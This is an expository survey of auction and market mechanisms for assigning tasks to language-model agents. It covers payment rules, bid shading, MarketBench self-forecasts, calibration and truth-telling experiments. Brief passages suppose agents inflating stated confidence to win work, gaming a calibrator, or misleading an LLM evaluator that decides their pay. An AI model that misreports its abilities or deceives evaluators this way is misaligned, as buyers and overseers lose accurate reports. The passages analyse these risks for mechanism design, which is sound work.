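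Agents that choose their own bids might not settle on a sequence that is good for the whole group. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) found conditions under which the best sequence is an equilibrium. They define an agent's value for a state as the total reward to expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. If every agent bids this amount, the best agent wins each step. To encourage such bids, they use a second-price auction, where honesty is a dominant strategy for a bidder whose value is fixed. In a chain, however, the value depends on what the next buyers will bid. Honest bidding is therefore best only if the later bidders are honest too, so it is a Nash equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

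Under the second-price rule, the buyer also pays only the second-highest bid, while the seller should receive the highest, because that is what the state is worth to its best user. Nothing then stops the winner from bidding far more than the state is worth to it. Chang and colleagues give the example of two agents that value a state at 1 and 2. If the agent that values it at 1 bids 100 and the other bids 0, the agent with the lower value wins, and neither can gain by changing its bid. The seller receives 100 for something worth at most 2, so agents earlier in the chain compete to produce it. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

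Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every agent an exact copy. Both copies value a state equally, so in the honest equilibrium they bid the same amount. This makes the highest and second-highest bids equal, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. They tested this on a line of six positions with a reward only at the far end. Without copies, and with sellers receiving only what buyers paid, bids fell almost to zero and the agents failed to learn the direct route. With copies, the bids passed the value of the reward back to the starting position.

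The copies also remove all profit. If two identical writers each bid 80 cents for the file, the winner pays 80, spends 20 and collects 100. This didn't matter to Chang and colleagues, whose agents were parts of one program. But as Gemp and colleagues point out, an owner that risks real money on model calls has no reason to join a market where the expected gain is zero. Nor would any owner supply a copy of its own agent to compete against it.

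### Three payment rules on a two-step chain

Without copies, the highest and second-highest bids differ, and the payment rule determines who gets the difference. Gemp and colleagues compare three rules:

- Under the second-price rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid, the seller receives the highest, and the platform makes up the difference.
- Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the same amount.
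- Under the first-price rule, the buyer pays its own bid and the seller receives it.

In the earlier example of the researcher and the writer, the writer values the file at 80 cents. A second writer, which needs 30 cents to write the answer, would value it at 70. The table shows what happens to the file with only the first writer in the market and with both. The first-price results are for a first writer that has learned to bid just enough to win. All amounts are in cents, and the researcher's gain is what remains after its cost of 10, before it pays for the question.

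| Buyers | Rule | Writer pays | Researcher receives | Platform adds | Researcher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Second-price | 0 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| One | Credit-conserving | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| One | First-price | 1 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Two | Second-price | 70 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Two | Credit-conserving | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Two | First-price | 71 | 71 | 0 | 61 |

With one buyer, only the second-price rule keeps the researcher in business, and it costs the platform 80 cents on a task worth 100. The subsidy has no upper limit. If one owner controlled both the researcher and the writer, the writer could bid 1,000 cents and the platform would owe the researcher nearly all of it.

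Under the other two rules, the researcher loses money on every file and stops buying questions. The writer then has nothing to buy, and a task that would have produced 70 cents of welfare (100 − 20 − 10) goes undone. The writer would do much better by paying 11 cents each time. But the research is already finished when the writer bids, so a writer that looks only at the current sale has no reason to pay for it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A writer that planned over many tasks could avoid it, and so could a researcher that committed in advance to a minimum price. Gemp and colleagues' agents do neither, because each one maximizes its profit on the current transaction.

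The second writer never wins, but its presence raises the researcher's income from almost nothing to about 70 cents.

Gemp and colleagues observed the collapse in a simulated translation network, where agents handled labels for languages and translated no text. Each agent could translate from one language into another at a set cost, and a finished job earned 1 dollar. Going from French to English cost 50 cents directly and 2 cents through Spanish. With a single agent for each language pair, the second-price rule needed a subsidy of 88 cents at the Spanish step. Under the other rules, agents early in the route went bankrupt. Their suppliers then had fewer buyers and went bankrupt as well, until the whole network failed. A job could have a lone buyer even where two agents were bidding, since the German state had two possible buyers but only one of them could help with any given job.

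When the researchers put two agents on each language pair, with costs up to 50% above or below the original figure, the market found the cheapest route from French to Korean, at 4 cents, without a subsidy. This depended on how the agents learned to bid. Two of the four learning methods did poorly until there were four agents per pair.

When few agents compete, a task can also go to the wrong agent instead of stopping. Suppose one researcher prepares a specialized file worth 80 cents to one writer and nothing to anyone else, while another prepares a plain file worth 50 cents to each of two writers. Under the credit-conserving rule, the specialized file sells for nothing and the plain one for 50 cents. The second researcher therefore outbids the first for the question, and 30 cents of value is lost if their research costs are equal. Chang and colleagues constructed a similar case in which,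 under this rule without copies, the agents keep circling in one state although a better route exists.

### Learning how far to shade

Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their main experiments because it needs no subsidy and the seller receives the whole winning bid. It isn't strategy-proof, though, because a winner profits only if it bid less than its value. Economists call this bid shading. If $v$ is the agent's value and $\xi$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, the shaded bid is

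$$b = \xi v ,$$

and the agent keeps $(1-\xi)v$ when it wins. A lower $\xi$ gives a larger profit per win and fewer wins.

Gemp and colleagues give each agent a small neural network that only bids, because language models forecast their own success and costs poorly, as Fradkin and Krishnan found. The language model does the work and stays fixed. The network learns what a state is worth from the resale income and costs that follow each purchase, and it also estimates the standard deviation of that value. It separately learns how far to shade its bids.

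The best of the four methods, mirror descent, adjusts the shading after every auction, and needs to know only whether the agent won:

$$\xi_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases} \xi\, e^{-\eta} & \text{after a win} \\ \xi\, e^{+\eta} & \text{after a loss.} \end{cases}$$

The step size $\eta$ is the estimated standard deviation, so an agent with a less certain estimate of a state's value changes its bid more. Training then moves the network towards the target. Suppose the writer values the file at 80 cents, bids 0.9 of that, or 72, and wins. With $\eta$ = 0.1, its next target is 0.9 × $e^{-0.1}$ ≈ 0.81, or a bid of 65. If it loses to the second writer at 65, the target goes back up to 0.9. While the second writer keeps losing, it raises its own fraction towards 1 and its bid towards 70. The first writer's bids therefore hover around its rival's.

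A lone buyer never loses, so its fraction keeps falling. If the writer followed each target exactly, 20 wins in a row would lower its bid from 72 cents to under 10 cents, less than the researcher spends on the file.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that Chang and colleagues had also used, did much worse in most of the tests. It makes a choice more likely if the profit exceeded the agent's recent average, and less likely otherwise. Early in training, when bids are low, winners earn a lot. Suppose the writer's average profit is 30 cents and competition then pushes the price of the file up to 71. Winning at 71 earns only 9 cents, which is below the average, so PPO lowers the bid even though it was right. If the writer bids higher and still loses, PPO lowers that bid too.

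The other two methods estimate the lowest bid that would win. Thompson sampling draws its bid at random around the estimate, so it loses half the auctions even when the estimate is perfect. The "Bayes-optimal" method bids below the estimate to increase its margin, treats each loss as confirming its existing estimate, and stops learning too early. These are the two methods that needed four competitors per step in the translation network.

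Under the two Vickrey rules, Gemp and colleagues set $\xi$ to 1, so those runs show the results of honest bidding but not whether agents would learn to bid honestly.

### What the market achieved and what it cost

Gemp and colleagues then ran the first-price market with real language models. For a test called News Market, they had a model invent 1,000 corporate and scientific scandals, so that no agent could answer from memory, and divided the 4,000 documents about them among four kinds of publisher. One question asks for a risk figure that set off an internal investigation at a company that a certain critic attacked on social media. The critic's post names the chief executive, a news story links the executive to a study, and a technical paper gives the figure. Two agents compete to search each publisher's documents, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones, and a sales agent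 writes the answer.

HotpotQA also requires combining facts. In this version, each of ten agents can read only one paragraph, and three other agents compete to answer. The table compares the market with ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and looking things up. Costs are in US cents per task and include everything the market ran. Flash-Lite and Pro are Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

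| Test | System | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | ReAct, Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| News Market | ReAct, Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| News Market | Market, mirror descent, Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| News Market | Market, PPO, Flash-Lite | 40.0% | 0.053 |
| HotpotQA | ReAct, Flash-Lite | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| HotpotQA | ReAct, Pro | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| HotpotQA | Market, mirror descent, Flash-Lite | 85.0% | 0.344 |
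| HotpotQA | Market, PPO, Flash-Lite | 58.0% | 0.292 |

In News Market, the mirror-descent market was 25 percentage points more accurate than a central agent on the same model, at three times the cost. Its accuracy was within about 5 points of the stronger model's, at a tenth of the cost. The active agents made a profit. In HotpotQA, the market was no more accurate than the central agent on the same model and cost eight times as much.

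Most of that HotpotQA cost came from the assessor, a central language model that reads the task so far and rates each agent's usefulness for the next step from 0 to 10. The assessor cost 0.325 cents per task, while the trading agents cost 0.019 cents, less than half as much as ReAct. In News Market, the assessor accounted for almost half the cost.

The assessor also does much of the routing. In these two tests, the bidding network sees little more than the score, so it essentially learns a price for each score. In News Market, the assessor's instructions even include the right order of work. It must give the sales agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts are there, and rate publishers that hold missing facts at 8 or more. ReAct had no assessor and worked from written instructions alone, while the bidders had trained on earlier tasks. Gemp and colleagues report no run in which the agent with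 the highest score acted without an auction, so the 25 points can't all be credited to the market. Prices did matter, since PPO bidders with the same assessor did worse than ReAct.

If the agents had competing owners, those owners might not trust the assessor, because a company that controls the scores can steer work to its own agents. But the assessor could also solve a problem for buyers. A buyer usually has to read a file to know what it is worth, and by then it may no longer need to pay for it. With an assessor, the buyer can bid based on the file's score without reading the file first.

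The comparison is closer on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, where the market determines how much effort goes into each problem. Some agents write solutions, others check them, and others revise them. After each check, the revisers bid against a "submitter", which hands in the current answer if it wins. The answer is therefore revised again only when some agent values another revision more than stopping. All the agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

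| Method | Accuracy | Revisions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always one revision | 70.54% | 1 |
| Always two revisions | 71.80% | 2 |
| A prompted model decides | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction's lead of 2.2 points over the prompted router is statistically significant. The router is a fairer comparison than ReAct because it chooses between the same two actions, revising or finishing, although it was also untrained. Gemp and colleagues measure resource use only by the number of revisions, which leaves out the assessor. They label these results as coming from PPO, so the method that failed in News Market worked well enough here.

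In all these experiments, the researchers supplied every agent, and the agents differed mainly in their prompts and the documents they could read. The market also handles only one step at a time, so two agents can't work on parts of a task in parallel. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

### How much welfare a first-price auction can lose

First-price auctions can also pick the wrong winner. If the first writer shades its bid for the file from 80 to 68 cents and the second shades from 70 to 69, the second writer wins and 10 cents of welfare is lost. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, a companion study by many of the same researchers, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) calculate how large such losses can be in equilibrium. They express the price of anarchy as the share of the best possible welfare that is achieved,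 the inverse of the ratio defined earlier.

A known result is that at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, always survives. The proof imagines a bidder with value $v$ that abandons its equilibrium strategy and bids a random amount $t$ between 0 and $(1-1/e)v$, with probability density $1/(v-t)$. If the highest rival bid is $p$, its expected profit is at least

$$\int_{p}^{(1-1/e)v} (v-t)\,\frac{1}{v-t}\,dt = \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)v - p .$$

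In equilibrium, no bidder can gain by switching, so the bidder with the highest value must expect at least this much profit. Welfare is the bidders' profits plus the price paid, which is at least $p$, so welfare is at least $(1-1/e)v$. The random bid depends only on the bidder's own value, so the argument works even though bidders don't know who values the task most.

Trivedi and colleagues improve on this figure for markets in which several models are nearly as good as the best one. Let $M$ be the average value of the best bidder. A market has a competitive floor at $\alpha$ if at least two bidders always value the task at $\alpha M$ or more. The winning bid then can't be below $\alpha M$. If it were, both of these bidders could win by bidding slightly more, but at most one of them is winning now, so at least one would gain by raising its bid. Welfare is therefore at least $\alpha M$, and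 the earlier argument saves a share of $1-1/e$ of whatever lies above the floor. Together, the share of welfare that survives is at least

$$\alpha + \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)(1-\alpha) = \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{e} .$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the guarantee rises from 63% to 82%, but it weakens quickly if the floor sometimes fails. When two bidders reach 90% of $M$ on only nine tasks out of ten, the guarantee falls back to 63%. It is 74% with four such bidders and 84% with sixteen.

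Trivedi and colleagues tested the auction on data from real models, using EmbedLLM, a collection of graded answers from 112 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. They estimated each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from its results on the 16 most similar prompts, and subtracted a cost proportional to the model's size. They then computed approximate equilibria for 110 of the models. The auction preserved 99.2% of the best possible welfare, and 98.8% when they looked for a bad equilibrium. The floor theorem guaranteed 79.9%. Sending each type of prompt to the model that was best on that type achieved 89.4%, but this rule used only the type, while each bidder was given its own chance of success on the particular prompt. Real agents would have to estimate that chance, and would do so less accurately.

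Welfare losses were larger when one strong model had no close rival. In a group of one good general model and three weak or specialized ones, the winner bid 29% below its value on average, and the bad equilibrium lost 5.1% of welfare, compared with 0.8% in a similar group with two good general models.

These figures are for single auctions, where a low price only moves money from the seller to the buyer. If the lone writer pays 1 cent for the file, the file still goes to the agent that values it most, so no welfare is lost by this measure. In a chain, the researcher has to fund its work from that price, so an auction can be efficient by itself and still bankrupt the researcher. The welfare guarantee therefore doesn't extend to Gemp and colleagues' market, but the minimum on the winning bid is useful there. If two writers always value the file at 70 cents or more, the researcher receives at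 least 70 cents in equilibrium.

A platform can create such a minimum itself. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that it enter its own model and openly bid that model's value. If the platform's model could get 40 cents of value from the file, the lone writer would have to pay at least 40 cents, and the researcher would stay in business.

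## Bidding on work an agent may fail to do: MarketBench

An agent can bid honestly and still misjudge its chance of success or its costs. If it expects to succeed 95% of the time but succeeds only 60% of the time, it can take a job from a better bidder even in a strategy-proof auction. IEMAS avoids the problem by having the platform predict results, and Gemp and colleagues train separate networks to bid. MarketBench tests whether language models could manage without such help by asking them to forecast their own success and costs before they start work.

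### When a market beats a fixed rule

Fradkin and Krishnan show why such forecasts matter with a model of two agents, a cheap one and a more expensive one that succeeds more often. Before bidding, each agent learns whether it can solve the task. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that would fail doesn't bid, and the buyer hires the cheapest bidder.

Suppose a finished task is worth 100 cents, and an attempt costs the cheap agent 10 cents and the strong agent 40. Half of all tasks can be finished by either agent, 30% only by the strong one, 10% only by the cheap one, and 10% by neither. The gain in the table is value minus cost, whoever receives it.

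| Rule | Tasks solved | Average cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap agent | 60% | 10 | 50 |
| Always the strong agent | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| Both at once | 90% | 50 | 40 |
| Cheap agent first, strong agent if it fails | 90% | 26 | 64 |
| Market | 90% | 18 | 72 |

Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market never does worse than using either agent alone or both at once. They don't compare it with trying the cheap agent first, which any buyer who can test the result could do. In this example, the market beats that rule by only 8 cents, all of it because agents decline tasks they would fail. The proof assumes that agents know exactly which tasks those are. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that a rough idea would be enough in practice, provided it adds something to what the buyer already knows.

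### What six models forecast

MarketBench takes its 93 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of bugs in open-source Python software, each with tests that show whether a repair works. Each of the six 2025 models read the bug description and the test commands, then estimated its chance of solving the task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need. The researchers compared these estimates with runs in which the model could use a command line, run tests and revise its work.

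| Model | Forecast success | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
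| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models succeeded at similar rates, between 75.3% and 80.6%, but their average forecasts of success ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Gemini was too confident and the three OpenAI models were too cautious.

All six models underestimated their token use. The typical forecast was about a fifth of the real figure, according to the paper's appendix and *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a blog post about the project. (The paper's main text gives a fiftieth, which the post reports for Gemini alone.) This may be partly because the published prompt doesn't mention what tools the agent will have. A model that assumes it will just write a single patch would forecast low token use.

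Better preparation doesn't solve this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) let eight models explore the code with their usual tools before forecasting their token use. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model still guessed too low. This is partly because the cost varies between runs of the same task. When an agent did the same task four times, its most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Forecasting also costs money. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the job itself, but those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the job.

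An agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success for every task and solves 80% of them is well calibrated, but its bids don't show a buyer which tasks suit it. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), is sensitive to both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between tasks. Only the two Claude models scored better than they would have by always forecasting their own average success rate. GPT-5.2's forecasts were 17 percentage points too low on average. The published figures imply that adding 17 points to each of them would only bring its score level with that of the constant forecast.

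### From a forecast to a bid

Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated what each model should bid if it believed its forecasts. An agent that wins a job pays for its tokens, collects its price if it succeeds, and pays a penalty of 2 dollars if it fails. With a chance of success $p$, a token cost $c$ and a penalty $K$, it breaks even at the price

$$b^* = \frac{c + K(1-p)}{p} .$$

If the tokens cost 10 cents, an agent that expects to succeed 90% of the time needs at least $0.33, and one that expects to succeed 60% of the time needs $1.50.

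Each auction has a single bidder. The buyer draws a secret reserve price at random between 0 and 1 dollar. If the agent's bid is no higher than the reserve, it gets the job and is paid the reserve if it succeeds. This works like a second-price auction with a random number in place of the rival's bid, so bidding the break-even price is optimal as long as the forecast is right. If the 90% agent bids 20 cents and the reserve is 25, it wins a job on which it expects to lose 7.5 cents. If it bids 50 cents and the reserve is 40, it misses an expected profit of 6 cents.

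Since no reserve is above 1 dollar, the 60% agent can never win. Even with free tokens, an agent needs a forecast above 67% to bid less than a dollar. GPT-5.2's average forecast was 63.2%, which is why it won only 5.4% of its auctions. Its real success rate would have justified a bid of roughly 50 cents, enough to win about half of them. Gemini's average forecast of 92.9% and tiny token estimate correspond to a bid of about 15 cents. That bid would win 85% of auctions, and Gemini won 84.6%. Gemini won so often because it was overconfident, since three of the other models were as successful at the tasks, or nearly so.

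The win rates are more reliable than the reported profits. Gemini reportedly made 30 cents per task, the most of any model, but it failed 19.4% of the tasks. If it won the tasks it failed as often as the ones it solved, penalties would cost it 33 cents per task and its successes would bring in at most about 40 cents, leaving a profit of no more than about 7 cents. The profit calculation therefore seems to omit some or all of the penalty for failures. GPT-5.2's result is less affected because it won so few jobs. It made under 1 cent per task, compared with 38.5 cents for an agent that knew exactly which tasks it could solve.

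The researchers calculated the bids by putting the models' forecasts into the formula, so the models never saw this auction. The results show what those forecasts would lead to, but not whether a model that chose its own bids would follow the formula.

### One market, two scores

In a separate test, the six models did bid on 50 of the tasks, each stating a price and a chance of success. The operator gave each task to the bidder with the best score, which combined the price, the stated chance, the expected cost and a penalty for failure. The agents had no command line and couldn't test their patches. If the first agent failed, a different one got a second attempt.

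| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market | 29 |
| The same market, run again | 23 |
| Market in which agents saw their own records | 28 |
| GPT-5.2-pro assigns the tasks | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 does every task | 24 |

The two runs of the same market differ by six tasks, and no two rows in the table differ by more, so the test can't rank these arrangements. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the market's early lead over GPT-5.2 mainly to having several models to choose from, which is plausible because the central router had the same choice and did about as well. They attribute most of the drop in the second run to Gemini, which won more jobs by bidding aggressively and did them badly.

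The working environment mattered more than the routing. With full tools, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same tasks, and a perfect choice of model for each task would have solved 42. In another run, with different tools and twice the time, GPT-5.2 solved 35 but used about 55 times as many tokens as the market's first run. An agent's chance of success depends on its budget, so Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that future bids list the chance of success at each budget. Agents would need even better self-knowledge for this than for a single forecast.

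### Newer models and harder tasks

Correcting each model's forecasts by its usual error is unreliable because the error changes with the difficulty of the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same generation of models on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% success before starting and achieved 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex was also too confident, although a close relative had been too cautious in MarketBench. Raising GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts on the basis of the MarketBench results would have made them less accurate.

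*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) found a similar pattern on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by between 22 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. The best systems now solve 87% of the harder set, so they can't overestimate their average success rate by more than 13 points. They could still be unable to tell which tasks they will fail.

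### Records, scores and payment for success

Fradkin and Krishnan also tried showing each model a short summary of its past results, including its success rate on other tasks, its usual forecasting error and how much it underestimated its token use. The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than a constant forecast, and average profit in the simulated auction barely changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents. The summary gave the models information about their general ability, but assigning work through a market requires estimates of how good they are at a particular task.

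Experience had a similar effect in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, where Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The model could solve half of them. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of their own chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and began to make money, although it got no better at telling which ones it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing.

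A proper scoring rule pays an agent based on its forecast and the result, so that the agent expects to earn the most by reporting its real belief. One such rule pays $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of success and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that expects to succeed 60% of the time earns 0.76 on average by saying so and 0.67 by claiming 90%. In an auction, though, the higher claim may also win the job, and a profit of more than 0.09 from the job would make the exaggeration worthwhile.

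Paying an agent for accuracy doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, but a developer can use the same payment rule as a training reward. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, in a text-based household simulation. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the model worse at the tasks. The model learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, which is what a bidder needs. It had more trouble telling good and bad attempts at the same task apart, but a bidder has to commit before that difference appears.

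When agents are paid only for success, overconfidence can lose them money. In the auction designed by Chen and colleagues, a winner whose answer fails receives nothing and still owes the runner-up's surplus. Suppose a task is worth 10, and an agent with a cost of 2 believes it will succeed 95% of the time but succeeds only 60% of the time. It reports the surplus it expects, 7.5, beats a rival with a surplus of 6, and loses 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 6 − 2). Its owner will eventually notice, but until then the rival loses work it should have won.

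If all of an agent's rivals bid as though a task were hard, it probably is, and the most optimistic agent may win because it overestimates its chances the most. Chen and colleagues' guarantee that agents gain nothing by misreporting holds exactly only if the other bids would not change an agent's estimate of its own chances. If they could change it by up to 10 percentage points, the agent might gain up to 1 by misreporting on a task worth 10.

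### Agora's corrected bids

The platform can also correct the forecasts before comparing them. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that splits a question into steps and asks each model how confident it is about each step. A calibrator, trained on earlier questions with known answers, converts the stated confidence into an estimated chance of success, using different corrections for different kinds of task. The system then subtracts a charge for cost and picks the model with the highest score. In the main tests, this charge was so small that it mattered only in near-ties. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each test's standard.

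| Test | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

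The auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five tests when it used raw confidence. Correcting the confidence helped on all five, most on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it. It helped less on SciCode because the calibrator had learned from programming contests, not scientific code. Some of the gains are smaller than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. The MMLU-Pro result relies on feedback from the answer key during the test. Without that feedback the score was 70.7, compared with 70.0 for a single model with questions split into steps.

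Agora has no payments, so it gives a self-interested agent no reason to be honest. If answers given with 95% confidence have usually been right, an agent that wants more work can state 95% every time until the calibrator adjusts. Fradkin and Krishnan propose a related arrangement for real markets, in which the buyer weighs each bid by the agent's forecasting record and its reputation on similar tasks. The agent's owner would then have a reason to protect that record, but a new agent would have no record, and an old record might not apply to an updated model.

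### Paying on a model's reading of the work

All these remedies depend on someone checking whether the job succeeded. Software often comes with tests, but a market report or a legal summary doesn't, so a platform may be tempted to let a language model read the result and decide who gets paid.

Results from Kaddour and colleagues suggest that this would be risky. Their reviewers could read the finished patch and the surrounding code but not run anything. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance that a patch was correct, when only 35% were. Gemini estimated 77%, when only 22% were. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. Suvarna and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the records of 32 attempts at each task and asked it to find one that had worked. It succeeded on 64.6% of tasks, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect one. Reading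 the records is therefore better than guessing, but these agents weren't trying to mislead anyone, and an agent whose pay depends on the reader's judgment would have a reason to.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes letting an agent's report influence the buyer's decision but not the verdict that determines the agent's pay. For example, a provider's plan can help it win a contract, while its bonus depends on hidden tests or an independent audit. Two separate calls to a language model aren't enough if the second includes the provider's own account of its work.

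When some influence remains, Della Penna measures it by comparing the actual evaluator with a reference that the report cannot affect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between them in the probability of any verdict, and $L$ the gap between the highest and lowest payment. The actual evaluator can then reduce the expected pay for an honest report by up to $L\varepsilon$ and raise the pay for a false one by the same amount. Honesty remains the best choice if

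$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount by which honesty would pay better under the reference, and $D$ is anything the agent gains from swaying the buyer's decision itself.

If a platform paid a 10-dollar bonus with the probability that the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer assigned to each patch, $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.38, the reviewer's average error. The theorem would then guarantee honesty only if it were worth more than 7.60 of the 10 dollars. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because it would increase the rewards for honesty and for misleading the evaluator in the same proportion. Random audits help because an agent can't influence the verdict in an audited case. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.38, honesty were worth 3.80 dollars under the reference and the agent had no other stake in the decision, the platform would have to settle more than half of all jobs by audit, without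 the agent being able to predict which ones.

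## Do language models tell the truth when truth pays? Auction and matching experiments

The models in MarketBench had to guess their chances of success, so even an honest one could bid badly. Experimenters can remove the guesswork by telling each model exactly what every outcome is worth to it. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the model's best report is then the true one. A model that reports anything else either has misunderstood the rules or is pursuing something other than its own payoff.

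Zhu and colleagues ran this test on second-price auctions and school matching. Their four main models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) are older and still make mistakes, so the main results show what helps a model that errs but are weak evidence of how well current models play.

### Why a rising price makes honesty easier

Each auction has three bidders, whose private values are random amounts from 0 to 49 dollars. One format is a sealed-bid second-price auction. The other is a clock auction, in which the price rises from zero in steps of 50 cents and each remaining bidder chooses at every step whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. Bidders aren't told when a rival leaves, so they get no extra information from the clock. Both formats are strategy-proof, and honest play in the clock auction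 means staying until the price reaches one's value.

The clock is also obviously strategy-proof, a property that the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. This means that from the first point where the honest plan and any other plan call for different actions, the worst outcome of the honest plan is at least as good as the best outcome of the other plan.

Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 dollars and the clock price has reached 6. Leaving now earns nothing, while staying with a plan to leave at 10 earns a profit if the rivals leave first and nothing otherwise. Once the price reaches 10, staying can't earn a profit because the bidder would have to pay 10 or more to win. At both points, the bidder can see that bidding honestly can't leave it worse off, without considering what its rivals will do.

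The sealed bid fails this test. An honest bid of 10 earns nothing at worst, because a rival may bid more, while a bid of 8 earns 10 at best, if both rivals bid zero. The honest bid still does at least as well as the lower one against any given pair of rival bids, but the bidder can see this only by comparing the two bids separately for each pair.

All four models bid closer to their values in the clock auction. The table gives each model's average bidding error in dollars (negative when bids were too low) and its error in the matching task described below.

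| Model | Sealed bid | Clock | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 | 2.6% |

These figures don't show that obvious strategy-proofness itself caused the improvement, because the clock changes several things. For instance, bidders answer a yes-or-no question instead of naming a number, and they see the current price. In experiments with people, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that seeing the clock improved bidding, but bidding step by step did not improve it significantly further.

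### Matching students to schools

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, assigns students to schools without money. Each student submits a ranking and applies to the first school on it. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. A school can drop a student it was holding when one with higher priority applies. The process ends when nobody is rejected.

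This example uses the priorities from the experiment, where each school has one place. The students' preferences are invented.

| School | Priority order | Student | True ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | A, B, C, D | A | y, w, x, z |
| x | B, A, C, D | B | y, x, w, z |
| y | A, B, D, C | C | x, w, z, y |
| z | B, A, D, C | D | w, x, z, y |

A and B both apply to y, C applies to x, and D applies to w. School y keeps A and rejects B. B then applies to x, which drops C. C applies to w, which drops D. D applies to x, which rejects it, and then to z, which has a free place. The result is A at y, B at x, C at w and D at z.

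B lost nothing by applying to y first, because x had accepted C's earlier application only provisionally. Under the older Boston mechanism, schools accept students permanently in every round, so x and w would both have been full by the time y rejected B. B would have ended up at z, its last choice, and would have done better by falsely ranking x first. Under deferred acceptance, honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students, so B has no reason to lie.

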